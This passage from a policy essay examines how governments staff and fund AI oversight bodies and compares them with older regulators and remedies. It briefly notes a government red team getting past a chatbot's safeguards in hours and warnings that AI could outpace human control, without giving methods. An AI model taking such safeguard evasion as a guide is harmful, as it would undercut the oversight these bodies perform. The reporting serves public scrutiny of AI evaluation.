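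The opposite arrangement, in which a majority can outvote the specialist, has a mixed record. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's insurance expert was the only member to vote against designating MetLife. His recorded dissent gave MetLife and the court a detailed objection from inside the council, although the judge who overturned the designation did not rule that the expert had been right about the danger. A public dissent has little downside and makes it harder for the majority to ignore the person who knows the subject best.

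NASA's model works only where engineers can state in advance what counts as safe. They could do that for a seal at a given temperature. There are still few agreed requirements for containing AI agents, so a technical authority would have to write requirements before it could enforce them.

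## What it takes to build and keep each kind of expertise

An authority that set safety requirements for AI agents would need engineers who can write them, and most of those engineers work for the companies it would oversee. Generalists are easier to hire, but governments tend to move them to other posts before they know a subject well, and to close their offices when money is short.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

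Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call the job a "tour of duty". The maximum on the US federal government's general pay scale is about the same, just under $200,000.

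The gap is larger than salaries alone suggest. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Officials who test a company's models can hardly own shares in it, so other experts who join from the industry may have to make similar sacrifices. A sense of public duty may be enough to staff a team of a hundred, but relying on it for an inspectorate of thousands would be risky.

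Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, whereas a nuclear inspector can use much the same accounting methods for a whole career. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the developer, and once the developer fixes a fault, the team has to find another way in. Short stints in government bring in people with recent industry experience, but they take what they have learned with them when they leave.

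Specialists also need expensive equipment. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is, because the result depends on how much computing power the testers use (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agency with good staff but a small computing budget could therefore judge a dangerous model to be safe.

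### Three AI bodies in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American and European counterparts have very different resources and powers. The British figures below come from the institute itself, and most of the American ones come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Office |
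| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million to set up |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, order changes and impose fines |
| Previous names | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None |

The British institute opened in November 2023, and its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included both safety and security in the institute's scope. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took the change as a sign that ministers cared less about ethics. According to Security Matters, Hogarth answered that the institute had concentrated on security from the start, though it also gained a team on criminal misuse.

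The institute kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. At the end of November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

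The institute still depends on companies' goodwill. In 2024 three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give it the access it wanted before releasing their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. By April 2026 its access was much better. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

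Ministers have not turned that access into a legal right. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*). Even after the directors' warning, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards.

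The American centre has had a much worse year. Three people led it between April and July 2026. The first lost the job within days, and the second, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

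The centre's latest name followed a September order, described in Executive Gov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*, telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more money. Both could happen, since officials who control a budget can also influence what its recipients publish.

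The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. But it recruits its technology specialists from among EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who have built leading models in London and San Francisco. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe while enforcing the rules on it, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did for nuclear power. In late 2026 the Office was still too new to judge whether its legal powers make up for these weaknesses. So far, the institute with no powers has the stronger public record of finding faults in models.

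### What companies let outsiders see

Even an excellent specialist can assess only what a company discloses. The British institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of information. A tester who knows only how a finished model behaves may miss a fault that its training data would reveal.

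In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, gained much deeper access to a company. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers had access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

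The public could read that conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers.

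Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could also have shown rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing such methods could make the race more dangerous. But readers can't see the deleted passages, so they can't tell which reason explains each cut.

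METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Its access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately called a doubling plausible, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026)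 had been more critical in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report relied partly on a weak staff survey and did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and Anthropic invited it to do the assessment. A government body with a legal right to the evidence could read the full version and keep it secret. The public would still have to trust that body, but it would not need the company's permission to do another assessment.

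Governments can become dependent on the companies whose AI models they test. Britain plans to spend £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The same package gives the AI Security Institute, which tests those companies' models, another £120 million.

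### The trade-off between skill and control

Political scientists Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state cannot both get the most from private experts and fully control them. Experts under loose control may neglect work the state needs or sell dangerous technology to its rivals. Tight rules reduce these risks but make the experts less useful.

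Their theory predicts a state's actions from how fast the technology is changing and how strongly the state competes with others.

| Technological change | Competition between states | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Government and companies build skills together |
| Strong | Moderate | Voluntary codes with little enforcement |
| Moderate | Strong | Government builds its own capacity |
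| Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons through all four responses over several decades. They expect no arrangement to last, because each leaves officials dissatisfied. They studied only one country and one kind of technology, and recent policy on civilian AI fits their theory only partly. Both pressures were strong in 2026, and the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, but the White House accord that September was voluntary.

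A regulator can also learn from people it neither employs nor controls. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a George Washington University study, examines how American regulators dealt with gene therapy and automated vehicles. It draws on the concept of absorptive capacity from business research, meaning an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge. Companies build this capacity to beat their competitors, but the regulators also treated it as a public good. They used their own resources to help people outside their agencies understand and use new knowledge, through what the study calls "convening" and "seeding".

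The study's two technologies posed different problems for regulators. Gene therapies fitted the Food and Drug Administration's existing process for experimental drugs, so a single agency could build on what its reviewers already knew. Automated vehicles did not fit the existing division of work, in which states license drivers and a federal agency sets vehicle standards, because the vehicle now does the driving. An agency can build on its specialists' knowledge most easily when a new technology falls within its existing responsibilities. Two cases are enough to show that regulators use these methods, but not how much the methods improve their decisions.

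### Expertise in American courts since 2024

American courts now give less weight to agencies' expertise. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, and an agency's view counts only if it persuades them.

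Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She thought, for example, that an agency was better placed than a court to decide which chains of amino acids count as a "protein" under the law on biological medicines. The day before, the Court had published an opinion on smog that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide when it meant nitrogen oxides. The Court later corrected the mistake, but it gave her argument some support.

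The legal scholars Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56% when they applied a weaker test of whether the agency was persuasive, and 39% when they gave no deference. The effect of *Loper Bright* is probably smaller than this gap, because judges may have chosen *Chevron* more often when the agency already had a good case.

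Specialists still matter in disputes about facts. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies' technical judgements in environmental reviews. A body with a broad mandate depends more on how judges interpret the law. If Congress told an office to reduce "dangerous competition" in technology, a judge would decide what the phrase covered. Congress can still explicitly leave a definition to an agency, but legislators have to know in advance which definitions will matter, so they now have more need for technical advice of their own.

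### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had the Office of Technology Assessment to provide that advice. The office opened in 1974 and produced about 750 reports on subjects from lie detectors to acid rain. It employed many scientists, but it was a generalist institution because its mandate covered any technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. For each large study, it assembled a panel of outside experts, companies and campaign groups, and it gave Congress a list of options rather than a recommendation.

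This breadth let the office compare technologies. A 1993 report examined nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. It estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spread over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. That put the death toll from a biological attack in the same range as that from a nuclear one. A regulator responsible for only one kind of weapon would have had little reason to make that comparison.

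In its last year the office had 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Republicans won both houses in the 1994 election after promising to shrink government, and closing one of Congress's own offices was a visible way to start. Critics said that the office was slow, since a large study could take two years, and that it duplicated other advisers' work. Some conservatives also remembered a 1984 paper that called the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence too remote to be a basis for national policy. Congress ended the office's funding, and it closed in September 1995.

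Few influential people had a reason to fight for the office. Its main customers were the chairmen of congressional committees, and after forty years of Democratic control of the House, the new Republican chairmen had little experience of using it. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led a failed attempt to save it. No industry depended on the office, whereas biotechnology companies, for example, would benefit from a biotechnology office and can lobby for one.

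The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had taken on part of the work. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, on the use of biometrics at the border. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people. The team writes long assessments and two-page briefings on new technologies.

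GAO is harder to abolish because it can put a dollar figure on much of its work. For 2024, it reported about $76 in financial benefits for every dollar it spent. Most of those benefits come from finding waste, so GAO's auditors in effect protect their colleagues who study future technologies. The protection is incomplete. In 2025, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half before Congress decided to keep it level.

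### Getting credit for disasters that do not happen

Other offices with a broad mandate have no savings like GAO's to report, because when they succeed, the public has nothing unusual to notice. In a 2009 paper comparing American disaster spending with election results, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

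The White House's work on pandemics shows the effect on institutions. The Obama administration created a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the Ebola outbreak of 2014. In 2018 the Trump administration merged it into a larger unit, and the change became a big political issue only when COVID-19 arrived. Congress then passed a law requiring a permanent pandemic office, which opened in 2023, but the second Trump administration left it largely without staff despite the law.

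Such offices also have weak authority over departments, as Jann and Wegrich's theory predicts, so their staff rely on personal relationships and knowledge of how government works, which are lost when staff leave. In 2021–22, 13.6% of British civil servants left the service or moved to another department, the highest in at least a decade, according to the Institute for Government. That figure excludes moves within a department. In 2019 the institute estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year, and found that in some departments up to a quarter of the staff were new each year. Grama and Thomas add that turnover is highest at senior levels.

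Suppose a team warns ministers about a danger that will take four years to address. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 56% of the team will still be there at the end if yearly turnover is 13.6%, and 32% if it is 25%.

### Which remedies work

Governments cannot match what AI companies pay, but they can exempt an agency from the normal pay scale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission lost about a third of its lawyers, accountants and examiners between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let it pay more. Fewer people left afterwards, although a stock market crash had also made finance jobs scarcer. A 30% raise would take an American official's pay from $200,000 to $260,000, which may persuade someone already drawn to public service but will not close a gap of millions of dollars.

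Secondments, in which a company or university lends a person to the government, provide recent knowledge at little cost to the agency. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), written by people who were technologists at American agencies, suggests them to state regulators that have no technical staff yet. The fear is that people will go easy on a future employer. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) reports mixed evidence on this. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, presumably because toughness shows skill. Others find that commissioners who later joined the industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office. A ban on taking industry jobs straight after leaving government would address this shift, but it would also put off some good applicants.

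The evidence is strongest for outside evaluators, and it shows that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has neither random assignment nor a common fund, though METR takes no fee. Checking an evaluation by repeating it would also be harder than it was with pollution, because two good evaluators can disagree about a model's risk, as METR's own staff did about how fast Anthropic was moving.

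Standing advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up, but a government can fill them with the wrong people or ignore them. According to von Knebel, only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists. The group dropped its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. The Food and Drug Administration's panels have more influence. One study of its decisions from 2008 to 2015 found that the agency disagreed with its advisers about 22% of the time, and was usually stricter than they were. But in 2021 it approved an Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, although none of its 11 advisers had accepted that the evidence showed the drug worked. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

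A panel is harder to ignore if its advice has legal consequences. Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead the Office to use its powers. This lets a few outsiders raise an alarm even if the Office's staff have missed the danger.

Regulators can also make companies do more of the work. Coglianese expects regulators always to know less about a new technology than the firms that make it. One answer, which he calls management-based regulation, is to require firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Governments already regulate food safety and chemical accidents this way. But an agency still needs people who can recognise a bad plan. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and one of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and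 another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The most useful remedy for generalists may be keeping them in the same job for longer. The head of GAO serves a fifteen-year term, which outlasts any president and most committee chairmen. A civil service could ask officials responsible for a long-term risk to stay for five years and pay them more if they do. But few ambitious officials would accept if the service still promoted mainly people who changed jobs.
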